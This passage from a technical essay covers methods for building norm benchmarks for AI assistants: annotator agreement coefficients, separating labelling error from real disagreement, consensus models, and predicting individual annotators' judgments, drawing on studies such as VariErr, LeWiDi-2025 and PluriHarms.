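These correlations are reassuring about how societies rank on values, but nobody has made the same comparison for everyday norms. Eriksson and colleagues also found that averages based on students alone correlated at 0.98 with averages based on the full sample. Students made up most of that sample, which partly explains the high correlation, so comparing students with non-students would be a harder test.

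Careless answers were another concern. Only 15,599 participants passed the attention check, and the pass rate varied widely between societies. Random clicking pulls a society's averages toward the middle of the scale and can make its norms look weaker than they are. The main results about differences between societies held when the researchers excluded everyone who failed the check.

Most strikingly, norms varied far more between situations than between societies. People nearly everywhere agreed on which combinations of behavior and situation were the worst, and on what was wrong with them. For example, they considered kissing in a job interview vulgar and laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate.

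The differences between societies were related to whether people put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers measured this using nine dilemmas, such as whether to cause someone pain or be disloyal to kin. Societies that favoured care and liberty were more permissive overall and especially tolerant of vulgar behaviour, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour.

Response styles could account for part of the difference in overall permissiveness, since a society whose members tend to choose high ratings will look permissive. They are less likely to explain the rest of the pattern, because a habit of giving high ratings would raise the scores for both vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour, and couldn't make a society more tolerant of one and stricter about the other.

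The study tested the nine dilemmas for measurement invariance. Configural invariance held, since the dilemmas reflected a single attitude in every society, but full invariance failed because some items were biased. The researchers used a statistical model that allows for biased items and advise caution in comparing societies. The test covers the measure of moral values, not the 150 norm ratings, each of which is a single question.

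Norms also changed over time. The researchers compared their data with a survey from 2000 to 2003 that covered 12 of the behaviours. On average across 22 societies, the acceptability of crying rose by 0.56 points on the six-point scale and that of listening to headphones by 0.48, while flirting fell by 0.34 and arguing by 0.31. These changes are small for two decades, so an answer key about such behaviour can probably stay accurate for years. Norms about AI assistants may change faster. The study's 15 behaviours also don't include passing on someone's news or speaking to a superior, and the researchers note that they didn't study hierarchical situations.

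### Country as a stand-in for culture

All these surveys group people by country or region, and they often attribute the differences to culture. Many use the psychologist Geert Hofstede's dimensions, which score each country on traits such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. According to Bauer and colleagues, Hofstede developed them from data on 116,000 IBM employees, gathered between 1967 and 1973. The scores describe countries relative to one another and aren't meant to describe individuals.

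Li and colleagues found that countries' scores on six cultural dimensions predicted people's answers slightly better than the countries' names did, with 76.80% accuracy compared with 76.35%. Everyone in a country has the same scores, so the scores contain no information that the country's name lacks, and the result does not show that culture matters more than nationality. The advantage probably comes from the prediction method, which may separate countries more easily by a number than by eight names. The score for individualism alone did as well as all six together.

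With only eight countries, it is also hard to separate the effect of individualism from the effects of wealth, law or history. *Differences in Online Privacy and Security Attitudes Based on Economic Living Standards* (Rho, Kobsa and Nguyen, 2018) instead compared 24,143 people in 24 countries by living standards. The Global Study has enough societies to test some alternative explanations, and its main findings held after the researchers accounted for national income. The findings also held after they adjusted for geography and language, which matters because neighbouring countries share much of their culture and so aren't independent cases.

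Even a large gap between countries leaves most of the variation within them. In the hospital scenario, the variance of the 40 votes (1 for accept, 0 for reject) is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Each country's average is 0.25 away from the pooled average, so the difference between countries accounts for 0.25² = 0.0625, or about a quarter of the total. The rest is disagreement among people in the same country. In the earlier sampling example, the gap between younger and older office workers in country B is 45 points, nearly as wide as the gap between countries. An assistant that relied on the national figure would not disclose the appointment even in an office of younger workers, most of whom would mention it.

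## Telling annotation error from real disagreement

Some of the variation within a country is error and the rest is real disagreement. Builders want to remove the error and keep the disagreement, and they usually start by calculating an agreement coefficient.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Two annotators who each accept 90% of disclosures at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa therefore corrects for chance:

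κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of scenarios on which the two agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random at their usual rates. If one gives answer k at rate p_k and the other at rate q_k, then P_e = Σ p_k q_k.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average difference between two people's answers to the same scenario, and D_e is the average difference between two answers drawn from the whole dataset. For yes-or-no answers, the difference is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For ratings, the builder can use the squared gap, so that a 1 and a 5 differ by more than a 4 and a 5. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing answers, so it suits crowdsourced data.

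The four versions of the hospital reply range from "away today" to naming the department. In country A, 20, 18, 16 and 5 of the 20 annotators accept them, in that order. Two annotators judging the same version disagree 23% of the time on average, while two answers drawn from all 80 differ 39% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.23/0.39 = 0.41. Alpha is 0.50 in country B. For both countries pooled, it is the same as for country A alone, although the countries' acceptance rates for the original reply differ by 50 percentage points.

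### When one answer is rare

*PrivacyAlign* shows how much kappa depends on base rates, or how common each answer is. Its annotators marked whether an AI agent's message leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task needed. They agreed on leaks 78.4% of the time and on omissions 75.8% of the time, yet kappa was 0.558 for leaks and only 0.120 for omissions.

Annotators marked omissions on only 16.5% of responses. Chance agreement on omissions is therefore about

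0.165² + 0.835² = 0.72

which leaves little room above chance:

(0.758 − 0.724) / (1 − 0.724) = 0.12

The published figures for leaks imply chance agreement of about 0.51. With that value, kappa for omissions would have been about 0.5, so the base rate explains most of the gap.

The omission labels are still unreliable, though. If two annotators disagree on 24.2% of responses and each marks an omission in 16.5%, they both mark one in only 4.4%. So when one annotator marks an omission, a second agrees just 27% of the time. For leaks, the same calculation gives at least 75%. The researchers plausibly suggest that annotators judged omissions largely by what the other response included, because they saw the two competing responses but not the agent's search results or memories. Better instructions wouldn't supply that missing context.

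Using a different coefficient, such as Gwet's AC1, can reverse the order. AC1 estimates chance agreement on a yes-or-no question as 2π(1 − π), where π is the overall share of yes answers. The resulting AC1 is about 0.67 for omissions and 0.58 for leaks. A builder should publish the raw agreement and the rate of each answer along with any coefficient, so that readers can redo the calculation.

### What low agreement can show

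Low agreement shows that different annotators would probably have produced different labels, but not who is wrong, or whether anyone is. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators agreed on whether texts were stigmatising 62% of the time. In the next round, a new annotator joined two of them and agreement fell to 39%. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of the items, against 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two. Two people with rates of 66.7% and 30.0% must disagree on at least 36.7% of items, however carefully they work. The new annotator may have needed training or may have had a lower threshold for stigma, and the agreement coefficient is the same in both cases.

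Low agreement sometimes comes from how blank answers are recorded. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, had three people label the emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.28 across eight emotions. One annotator had labelled only 184 sentences and left most of the rest blank. When blanks were counted as "no emotion", this person's F1 agreement with the others was about 0.08. On the 184 labelled sentences, it was 0.38 to 0.39, not far below the 0.49 between the other two on the same sentences. A norm survey should likewise record skipped questions separately from "reject" answers.

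High agreement can mislead too, because annotators can share a mistake. Munir and colleagues add that benchmark builders can raise kappa and alpha by removing people who diverge. Dropping the 18 annotators who reject the hospital disclosure would produce perfect agreement on it but make the benchmark worse.

### Asking the same person again

A more direct test is to give annotators some of the same scenarios again weeks later. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues reviewed the field in *Consistency is Key* and found that researchers rarely report how well annotators agree with themselves.

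Suppose each annotator has a settled view but gives the wrong answer by accident with probability e. They will contradict themselves 2e(1 − e) of the time when asked the same question twice. The 25% rate of self-contradiction that Xu and Jurgens cite would mean e is about 0.15. Even if everyone in country A accepted the hospital disclosure, about three of the 20 would reject it by accident, and four actually rejected it. Asking those four again would help distinguish error from disagreement. Three or four should accept the second time if they had slipped, or reject again if they meant it.

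In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in texts and later repeated some of the work. Agreement (alpha) between annotators was 0.319 at first and 0.327 later, while annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.442. If we loosely treat alpha as a share of the variation in labels, about a third was common to everyone, another tenth was stable personal judgment, and more than half changed between occasions, some of it perhaps because annotators learned. Experts were more consistent with themselves than non-experts (0.514 against 0.394).

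Changed answers can also follow a pattern. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared readings of three Sumerian myths that one expert made months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the parts differently. The labels followed similar sequences but started one step apart, so the changes weren't random slips.

A builder should also repeat a random selection of scenarios, not just the disputed ones, because items picked for extreme disagreement tend to look less extreme when measured again. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated 250 texts a second time, including some on which their first ratings had been more than 50 points apart. The two annotators' second ratings correlated with each other at 0.678, which was higher than the correlation between either annotator's first and second ratings. Part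 of the improvement in agreement was probably inevitable because of how the texts were chosen.

### Attention checks

An attention check is an item with a known answer, used to catch annotators who aren't reading. It works only if no careful person could answer differently. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) studies natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers planned to use 12 items with unanimous earlier labels as attention checks, but this failed because the new annotators' labels varied on those items too.

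The risk is greater for norms. A check designed on the assumption that everyone accepts telling a manager about a hospital visit will remove annotators who don't accept it. An instruction such as "choose 'reject' for this question" is safer because the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's values.

Checks on written answers need similar care. *PrivacyAlign* used a language model to flag vague explanations, reviewed the annotators who were flagged often, and deleted all work by those the review confirmed were poor. It also dropped answers marked "unsure" after reviewing them by hand. On a contested norm, "unsure" may be an honest answer that belongs in the soft label.

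### Written reasons and a second round

Annotators' reasons can show differences that their labels don't. One annotator might reject the hospital disclosure because "she probably told the office in confidence", and another because "health is never a manager's business". The first annotator is filling in missing context, while the second is applying a norm. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators gave the same label for different reasons in about 13% of cases.

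*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses annotators' reasons to identify labelling errors. Four annotators labelled 500 inference items and wrote a sentence to justify each label, producing 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and reasons, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers count a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still thinks their own reason makes sense.

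In one item, four annotators read that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for preprints, and judged whether preprints can cost as much as $5. One answered that they can, with the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but all four, including that annotator, later rejected this. Another called the two statements contradictory and later withdrew the label, though two colleagues found the reason sensible. The other two said that the text gives no maximum price, and all four accepted that.

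| Labels kept | Different labels per item | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| All from the first round | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those whose authors stand by them | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those that most of the other annotators accept | 1.28 | 0.69 |

By the strict definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) were errors. Many items still had more than one label after the errors were removed, so real variation remained. Alpha rose partly because deleting disputed labels leaves fewer disputes.

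Counting votes was a worse way to find these errors, because a label that few people choose is often defensible. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how likely they were to be errors and scored each ranking by average precision, where 100 is perfect and random order gets 14.7. Ranking by how few of 100 crowd workers had chosen a label scored 32.5, while ranking by the other three annotators' judgments of the reasons scored 46.5.

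For a norm benchmark, annotators' verdicts on their own reasons are safer to use than their verdicts on each other's. If one annotator from country B works with three from country A, the three can vote down a reason that is ordinary in country B. The builder could instead ask whether a reason makes sense for someone who lives in country B. Annotators' verdicts on their own reasons can be unreliable too, because people may abandon a minority view after reading everyone else's reasons.

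Later users of a dataset can also easily discard the second round's corrections. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used only VariErr's first-round labels, so its soft labels include answers that the annotators themselves later withdrew.

Chew and colleagues used the second-round judgments to examine whether the task has one truth or several. They estimated how much the acceptance of a reason depended on the judge (a variance of 1.16), the item (0.94), the particular pair of author and judge (0.23) and the author (0.02). They conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single truth, but the variances only partly support this. In their own ideal profile for individual truths, the author and pair variances are far above the item variance, whereas here they are far below it. The large judge variance mainly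 shows that some judges were stricter than others, and there were only four judges. Chew and colleagues also caution that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or the same training.

### Dawid–Skene and the price of one true answer

Many builders have only votes, with no reasons or repeats. They can still use the Dawid–Skene model, which allows each item only one true answer. In the model, annotator i gives answer l with probability π_kl^(i) when the truth is k. *DAiSEE* (2016), a video dataset about student engagement, sets out the procedure:

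1. Estimate the true answer to each item from the votes.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing their answers with those estimates.
3. Estimate the true answers again, giving more weight to annotators with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

This works well when a right answer exists. In *Help! Need Advice on Identifying Advice* (2020), workers marked which sentences contain advice, and the model's labels matched expert labels better than a majority vote did.

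With two norms it goes wrong. Suppose 11 annotators from country A and nine from country B judge 100 scenarios. The countries share a norm on 60 of them and hold opposite norms on 40, and nearly everyone answers faithfully. The first step adopts country A's answers throughout. Annotators from country A then appear to be right 99% of the time and those from country B 60% of the time. An annotator who is right with probability a gets a voting weight of

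log(a / (1 − a))

which is 4.6 for country A and 0.4 for country B. All nine annotators from country B together now count for less than one from country A. The model reports near certainty about scenarios that split the panel 55 to 45, and it rates nine careful people as barely better than guessing.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) found the same effect in simulations. They created 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and gave each of 500 items five labels. As the groups disagreed about more items, Dawid–Skene and similar models stayed accurate for the majority but increasingly missed the minority's answers. Their alternative, NUTMEG, estimates one true answer per group. It recovered most answers for both groups. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for a standard model.

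NUTMEG requires each annotator's group membership. It also has little data on small groups, since with five labels per item and a 20% minority, about a third of items will have no minority label. More seriously for norms, it assumes that everyone in a group would give the same answer if they tried. In the hospital scenario, it would attribute the four rejections of the disclosure in country A and the six acceptances in country B to a lack of effort.

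### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists faced a similar problem when they asked members of a culture about it without knowing the correct answers. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) also estimates an answer key and each person's competence, but it adds a test of whether a single key exists. The theory assumes that everyone shares the same key, that people answer independently, and that each person's competence is the same for every question.

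The method starts with an agreement matrix, which records the share of questions M_ij on which each pair of people i and j gave the same answer. With L possible answers, correcting for lucky guesses gives

M*_ij = (L × M_ij − 1) / (L − 1) ≈ D_i × D_j

D_i is person i's competence, the probability that they know an answer rather than guess it. In one test, two students gave the same answer to 34 of 40 true-or-false questions, an agreement rate of 0.85, or 0.70 after correcting for guessing. Their estimated competences were 0.90 and 0.76, and the product, 0.68, is close to the corrected rate.

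Factor analysis finds the competence scores that best fit all the pairs. A vote that gives more weight to more competent people then produces the answer key. For 41 students, competence estimated without the correct answers correlated at 0.93 with their actual scores, and the method got 39 of the 40 questions right. It got the question of whether the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton wrong because most of the students mistakenly thought so.

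The test for a single key uses eigenvalues, which measure how much of the matrix each underlying pattern explains. If everyone shares a key, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second (a common rule of thumb is at least 3 to 1), and everyone should have a positive score on the first pattern. For the students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about 5 to 1. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, propose a different test of fit that doesn't rely on this ratio.

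The rule can miss a second key. Suppose the annotators come from two countries and are all equally competent in their own norms. Ignoring sampling noise, the ratios are:

| Annotators (A + B) | Scenarios with opposite norms | First eigenvalue / second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 + 20 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 20 + 20 | 25% | 3.0 |
| 20 + 20 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 32 + 8 | 40% | 4.3 |

The test needs balanced groups. When the two countries have equal numbers of annotators, they can hold opposite norms on a quarter of the scenarios and the test will still treat them as one culture. When only eight of 40 annotators come from country B, it treats them as one culture even when they hold opposite norms on 40% of the scenarios. In that case, if everyone's true competence is 0.80, the method rates the annotators from country B at about 0.21, much as Dawid–Skene would.

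When two keys appear, the second pattern usually has positive scores for one group and negative scores for the other. The builder should then analyse each group separately and keep a key for each group that passes. It is better to form the groups by country or another known characteristic than by the answers, since people grouped by their answers will look alike even if the grouping reflects only noise.

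Some groups have no shared answer key for a question. Romney and colleagues analysed how people in a Guatemalan town classified 27 diseases. When the question was which diseases are contagious, the first pattern in the answers explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%, with an average competence of 0.82. When it was which diseases need hot or cold remedies, the first two patterns explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative competence scores. The researchers analysed the other 12 separately and got 24% and 22%. They concluded that these people had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies. When a norm benchmark's annotators show no shared answer key, it should keep the soft labels and drop the gold label.

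The theory also requires more consensus than many norms have. Romney and colleagues suggest that its assumptions probably fail if the average correlation between people falls much below 0.3. If every scenario split like the hospital one, the average correlation would be 0.36 in country A but 0.16 in country B, where 70% reject the disclosure. Romney and colleagues also exclude personal preferences from the theory.

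### Testing language models for consensus

In *Carefully Considering Culture* (ACL 2026), Pothugunta and Lalor applied a version of the theory to language models. They took human answers from the World Values Survey in ten countries and 12 subject areas, then asked ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, how someone from each country would answer. Using six wordings of each question with each model gave them 60 sets of model answers per country.

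They estimated one consensus key for the people and another for the models, and measured how often the two matched. They also took the share of variation that the first pattern explained among models and subtracted the corresponding share among people. A positive result means the models agreed with one another more than people did. The table gives averages for five ethnically diverse countries (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States), then for five less diverse ones (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands).

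| Subject | Matching answers | Extra consensus among models |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.80, 0.88 | +0.23, +0.12 |
| Religious values | 1.00, 0.80 | +0.17, +0.18 |
| Science and technology | 0.36, 0.48 | +0.20, +0.15 |
| Social values, norms and stereotypes | 0.61, 0.63 | +0.04, +0.07 |
| Ethical values and norms | 0.34, 0.50 | −0.10, −0.22 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44, 0.36 | −0.03, −0.31 |

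On corruption and religion, the models mostly found the human consensus but exaggerated its strength, which majority accuracy alone would not have shown. On science, they agreed with one another on answers that people hadn't given. On happiness in the less diverse countries, they didn't match people's answers, and they agreed with one another less than people did.

The comparison has some weak points. The 60 sets come from only ten models, so some of their extra consensus may come from similar answers by the same model. Questions about corruption have four possible answers and those about science have ten, which makes an exact match harder on science. Several of the happiness questions are about whether the family has gone without food or medicine, which depends more on experience than on shared belief. The consensus answer is also a weighted average rounded to the nearest option. If half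 of a country answered 1 on a five-point scale and half answered 5, the consensus answer would be about 3, and a model could match it with an answer that nobody gave.

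## Predicting how individuals and groups will judge

A soft label of 0.80 for country A does not show which four annotators rejected the hospital disclosure or how those four would vote on the next scenario. A builder needs this information to test whether an assistant can predict what a particular user would accept. Predictions for individuals can also stand in for uncollected votes, such as the same annotators' verdicts on a new scenario.

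Researchers have tried several ways of telling a model whose judgment it should predict:

| Method | What the builder must collect | What it yields for a norm benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A separate output for each annotator | Often 1,000 or more labels per person | Each panel member's likely vote on new scenarios |
| Jury learning | About 20 labels per person from thousands of people, plus their backgrounds | The likely verdict of a chosen mix of annotators |
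| Demographic features | A short survey | Differences between groups, but little about individuals |
| A description of the person's values | A few earlier labels or a questionnaire | Predictions for new people, from a text they can correct |
| The person's earlier labels | A few labels, preferably dozens | Usually the best predictions for individuals |

### One output per annotator

A standard classifier turns a text into a list of numbers, and its final layer uses them to predict the annotators' majority label. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, instead gave each annotator a separate final layer. Each layer is trained only on that person's labels, while the shared network beneath is trained on everyone's.

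They tested this design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. The majority vote of the 18 predictions matched the human majority with an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Training 18 separate models took seven times as long and scored only 53.5, presumably because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

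The spread of the predicted votes also tracked real disagreement more closely than ordinary confidence measures did. The variance of yes-or-no votes, which can range from 0 to 0.25, averaged 0.049 when the predicted majority was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. Someone building a norm benchmark could use high predicted variance to choose which scenarios need a larger panel.

The method needs a lot of data from each person. The Gab annotators averaged about 4,800 labels each. On a second dataset, which covers six emotions, the method beat the majority-trained model on only two. After the researchers dropped the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, though the ranges of scores still overlapped. Sixty people who each judge 12 hospital scenarios would provide far fewer labels per person, so the method better suits a small permanent panel.

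*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces the burden by clustering annotators who tend to agree and training one output per cluster. This worked better than either majority labels or one output per annotator. But the builder has to give annotators enough of the same scenarios to measure who agrees with whom.

### Jury learning

The person who deploys a classifier can also choose whose judgments it should follow. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built such a system in *Jury Learning*, using 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. Most of the 17,280 annotators rated only 20 comments, so the researchers borrowed a design from film recommendation systems. Their model combines what it has learned about the comment, the annotator and the annotator's groups. When someone has given few ratings, the model can draw on ratings from similar people.

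The user specifies who fills the 12 jury seats, for example six women and six men. The system draws annotators who fit the seats, predicts each one's rating and averages the 12 predictions. It then repeats the draw many times and reports the median jury's verdict. The model's average error on individual ratings was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, the verdict changed on 14% of comments. This shows that a jury's composition affects its verdict, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better.

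For the hospital disclosure, a jury with three members from country A and nine from country B would lower the pooled acceptance of 0.55 to

0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.425

Anyone can calculate this from stored votes. Jury learning also predicts votes on scenarios that nobody has judged yet, but its juries can include only people like those in the dataset. The toxicity annotators all came from the United States, so none of its juries could represent another country.

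### Values and earlier labels

For a new user, the model needs other information about the person. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, 2025) compared three kinds: demographics, the person's earlier ratings, and a "value profile" that a language model wrote from those ratings. One profile includes the phrase "High tolerance for offensive language". They trained a second model to predict further ratings from this information and tested it on people whose ratings it had not trained on.

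They measured how much each kind of information helped as

I = H(answer | scenario) − H(answer | scenario, person)

where H is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. A model that knows only that 80% of country A accepts the hospital disclosure has an H of 0.72 bits. If descriptions of the annotators let it put a probability of 0.9 on each one's actual vote, H falls to 0.15, so the descriptions supply 0.57 bits.

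Earlier ratings helped most on the four largest datasets, and the best profiles kept more than 70% of the information in those ratings. Demographics added little except in an American opinion survey, where political affiliation was so informative that demographics beat the profiles.

Profiles lose some information, but a user can read and correct them. They can be wrong, because different values may lead to the same ratings, and they may reveal something the person would rather keep private. The researchers suggest letting people create their own profiles. Annotators in a norm benchmark already write part of a profile when they explain a vote with a reason such as "health is never a manager's business."

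### Why group averages mislead about individuals

In the earlier sampling example, 60% of office workers under 40 in country B accept the disclosure. A model that predicts "accept" for each of them is wrong for 40% of them. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that what holds for a group on average also holds for each member.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps a model that already has each annotator's labels. They took ratings from 5,002 people in the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues used. They started with a model that had one output per annotator and added layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. They also built a control version with people assigned to groups at random. Neither version significantly improved on the original model, and for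 most groups the random version had the highest average score.

The researchers suggest several possible explanations for their result. The model already had each person's labels, so information about their groups may have added little. Single attributes may also be too coarse, since men with different levels of education may judge differently. And group membership may matter more when the text is about that group.

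An older dataset supports the last reply. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset, in which three Muslim immigrants to the United Kingdom and three other people labelled tweets about Brexit for hate speech. There were only six annotators, but whenever the two groups split completely, the immigrants saw hate and the others didn't.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how well combinations of age, gender, race and education predict annotators' labels on five tasks, including rating the politeness of emails (25,042 ratings). They trained a language model on 147,297 labels from 2,614 people. For annotators in the training data, demographics improved predictions, but giving the model an arbitrary ID number for each annotator improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For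 new annotators, demographics hardly helped.

The gains had come mainly from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, such as the only Asian woman in her sixties with a college degree. Predictions for people with common combinations improved little. A unique combination in effect told the model which individual it was predicting. This is a particular danger for a small norm benchmark, because many people in a panel of 60 will have a unique combination. The builder should therefore test any demographic model on annotators who weren't in its training data.

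Group figures can still be useful for describing groups. All of the annotators in both studies were American, so the results can't show how much nationality helps. The evidence on demographics also conflicts. The 2025 study cites work by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions, but IDs made them worse than using the text alone.

### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

In the competition on learning with disagreement that Leonardelli and colleagues ran in 2025, 15 teams submitted predictions for four datasets:

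| Judgment | Scale | Items | Annotators | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm in a reply | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 4 to 6 |
| Irony, in nine languages | yes or no | 18,778 | 506 | 2 to 21 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 4 |
| Inference (VariErr) | three labels | 500 | 4 | 1 to 6 |

Task A asked for the distribution of labels on each item, and Task B for the label that each annotator gave.

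The overall winner, Opt-ICL, trained a language model on more than 40 datasets in which annotators often disagreed, and then on each competition dataset. To predict an annotator's label, it showed the model as many of that person's earlier labels as possible. The runner-up, DeMeVa, showed a language model ten earlier labels per annotator. Two other teams trained smaller models: twinhter paired each text with information about one annotator, and McMaster added demographics.

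The table gives the error on Task A and then on Task B. Lower is better, and the columns use different measures of distance.

| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Same meaning | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 / 0.156 | 0.422 / 0.289 | 1.200 / 0.119 | 0.449 / 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 / 0.172 | 0.469 / 0.300 | 1.120 / 0.134 | 0.382 / 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.835 / 0.228 | 0.447 / 0.319 | 0.983 / 0.080 | 0.233 / 0.124 |
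| McMaster | 0.803 / 0.213 | 0.439 / 0.311 | 1.605 / 0.199 | 0.638 / 0.343 |
| Most frequent answer | 1.170 / 0.239 | 0.518 / 0.316 | 3.231 / 0.362 | 0.595 / 0.345 |
| Random | 1.543 / 0.352 | 0.687 / 0.499 | 3.350 / 0.367 | 0.676 / 0.497 |

Individual annotators' answers were hard to predict when there were many annotators. On irony, a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer was wrong 31.6% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the winner. No other team did significantly better than this baseline, which came fifth overall on Task B. On sarcasm, the winner was off by about 0.8 points per rating on average, compared with 1.2 for the baseline.

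The much larger gains on the last two datasets come from only four annotators, each of whom labelled hundreds of items. The leading systems also used the annotators' written explanations. A builder who copies this approach should withhold the explanations for test scenarios, because they can reveal the answer.

Past labels helped more consistently than demographics. When the Opt-ICL team removed each kind of information in turn, it found that past labels produced large gains, while demographics had a negligible effect. The McMaster team, however, found that demographics helped its smaller model, especially nationality and ethnicity. For twinhter, information about annotators helped most on the datasets with few annotators, as one would expect if the attributes served to identify individual annotators.

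The three leading teams all solved Task A by predicting individuals' judgments and adding up the results, so a builder who needs only soft labels may still benefit from recording which annotator cast each vote. But every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test how well the systems would predict a new user's judgments.

### PluriHarms

Most datasets have too few labels per person to study individuals closely. In *PluriHarms*, presented at ICLR, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans each rate the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm). A language model had written 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful. The researchers selected the 150 from these versions, aiming for 64% from the middle three levels of harm. Raters disagreed, for example, about a request asking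 which objects the academic literature most often reports in cases of self-harm.

Ratings were higher among people who had experienced more online toxicity or who used social media more often, and lower among men, liberals and more educated people. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation had no significant effect on their own. Raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between them included, while features of the requests explained 27.3%.

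Even those small figures need caution. The analysis of traits accounted for differences between requests but not for each annotator's own tendency, so it treated one person's 150 ratings as independent evidence about the effect of a trait such as education. With only 100 people, some of the significant traits may be flukes.

Personalisation helped much more. The researchers set aside 50 requests for testing and gave GPT-4.1 different information from the other 100:

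| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Average error (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.263 |
| Average ratings of the other requests | 0.254 |
| A description of the person's values | 0.233 |
| The person's own ratings of the other requests | 0.196 |

Random guesses had an error of 0.386. Using the person's own ratings instead of average ratings reduced the error by 23%, but GPT-4.1 was still off by about 20 points on the 100-point scale.

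A norm benchmark can also have everyone judge the same borderline items and compare average examples with personal ones. The list of traits may not carry over, because Li and colleagues told annotators to use their own values, so the ratings are closer to personal preferences than to beliefs about what a group expects. A liberal and a conservative might give the same answer if asked what people in their office expect.

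### Checking for leniency

A model can predict individuals' judgments fairly well by learning only how lenient each person is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adjusting a toxicity model's scores by a fixed amount for each annotator made it far more accurate about individuals. In the value-profile study, sorting the annotators of the DICES safety dataset into just two clusters kept 60% of the usable information, and the clusters differed mainly in overall sensitivity to toxicity. These differences may also reflect how people use a rating scale.

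The simplest check is a baseline that knows nothing else about the person. If m_j is an ordinary model's prediction for scenario j and y_ij is the rating from person i, the baseline predicts

ŷ_ij = m_j + b_i

where b_i is the average of y_ij − m_j over the person's earlier scenarios. A personalised model that can't beat this on new scenarios has probably learned only leniency.

The main PluriHarms comparison doesn't include such a baseline. If GPT-4.1's errors are roughly bell-shaped, their average size is proportional to their standard deviation, so a drop in average error from 0.254 to 0.196 means the variance fell by about 40%. If leniency accounted for that much of the variance, correcting for it alone would produce the whole improvement. Li and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers can check whether it does.

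Another test uses pairs of annotators with equal acceptance rates. Suppose two people judge 12 disclosures, covering every combination of two recipients (manager and client), two conditions (the colleague agreed or asked for discretion) and three levels of detail. One person accepts the six to which the colleague agreed, and the other accepts the six addressed to the manager. Both accept half, but they disagree on six disclosures. A model given only their acceptance rates makes the same predictions for both, so it can predict at most 18 of their 24 answers correctly, or 75%.

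If the model predicts each person's judgments from their earlier labels, the builder can also swap the two people's labels before generating predictions. If the error stays the same after the swap, the model isn't using the differences between them, and an assistant built on it couldn't distinguish the user who cares about consent from the one who cares about the recipient.

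## Asking the model for its answer

A model can give several different answers about the hospital disclosure. It might call the disclosure acceptable, estimate that 40% of people in country B would agree, and reject it when the prompt says to answer as an office worker there. These answers are compatible because the prompts ask for different things:

| What the builder asks for | Example prompt | What to score it against |
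|---|---|---|
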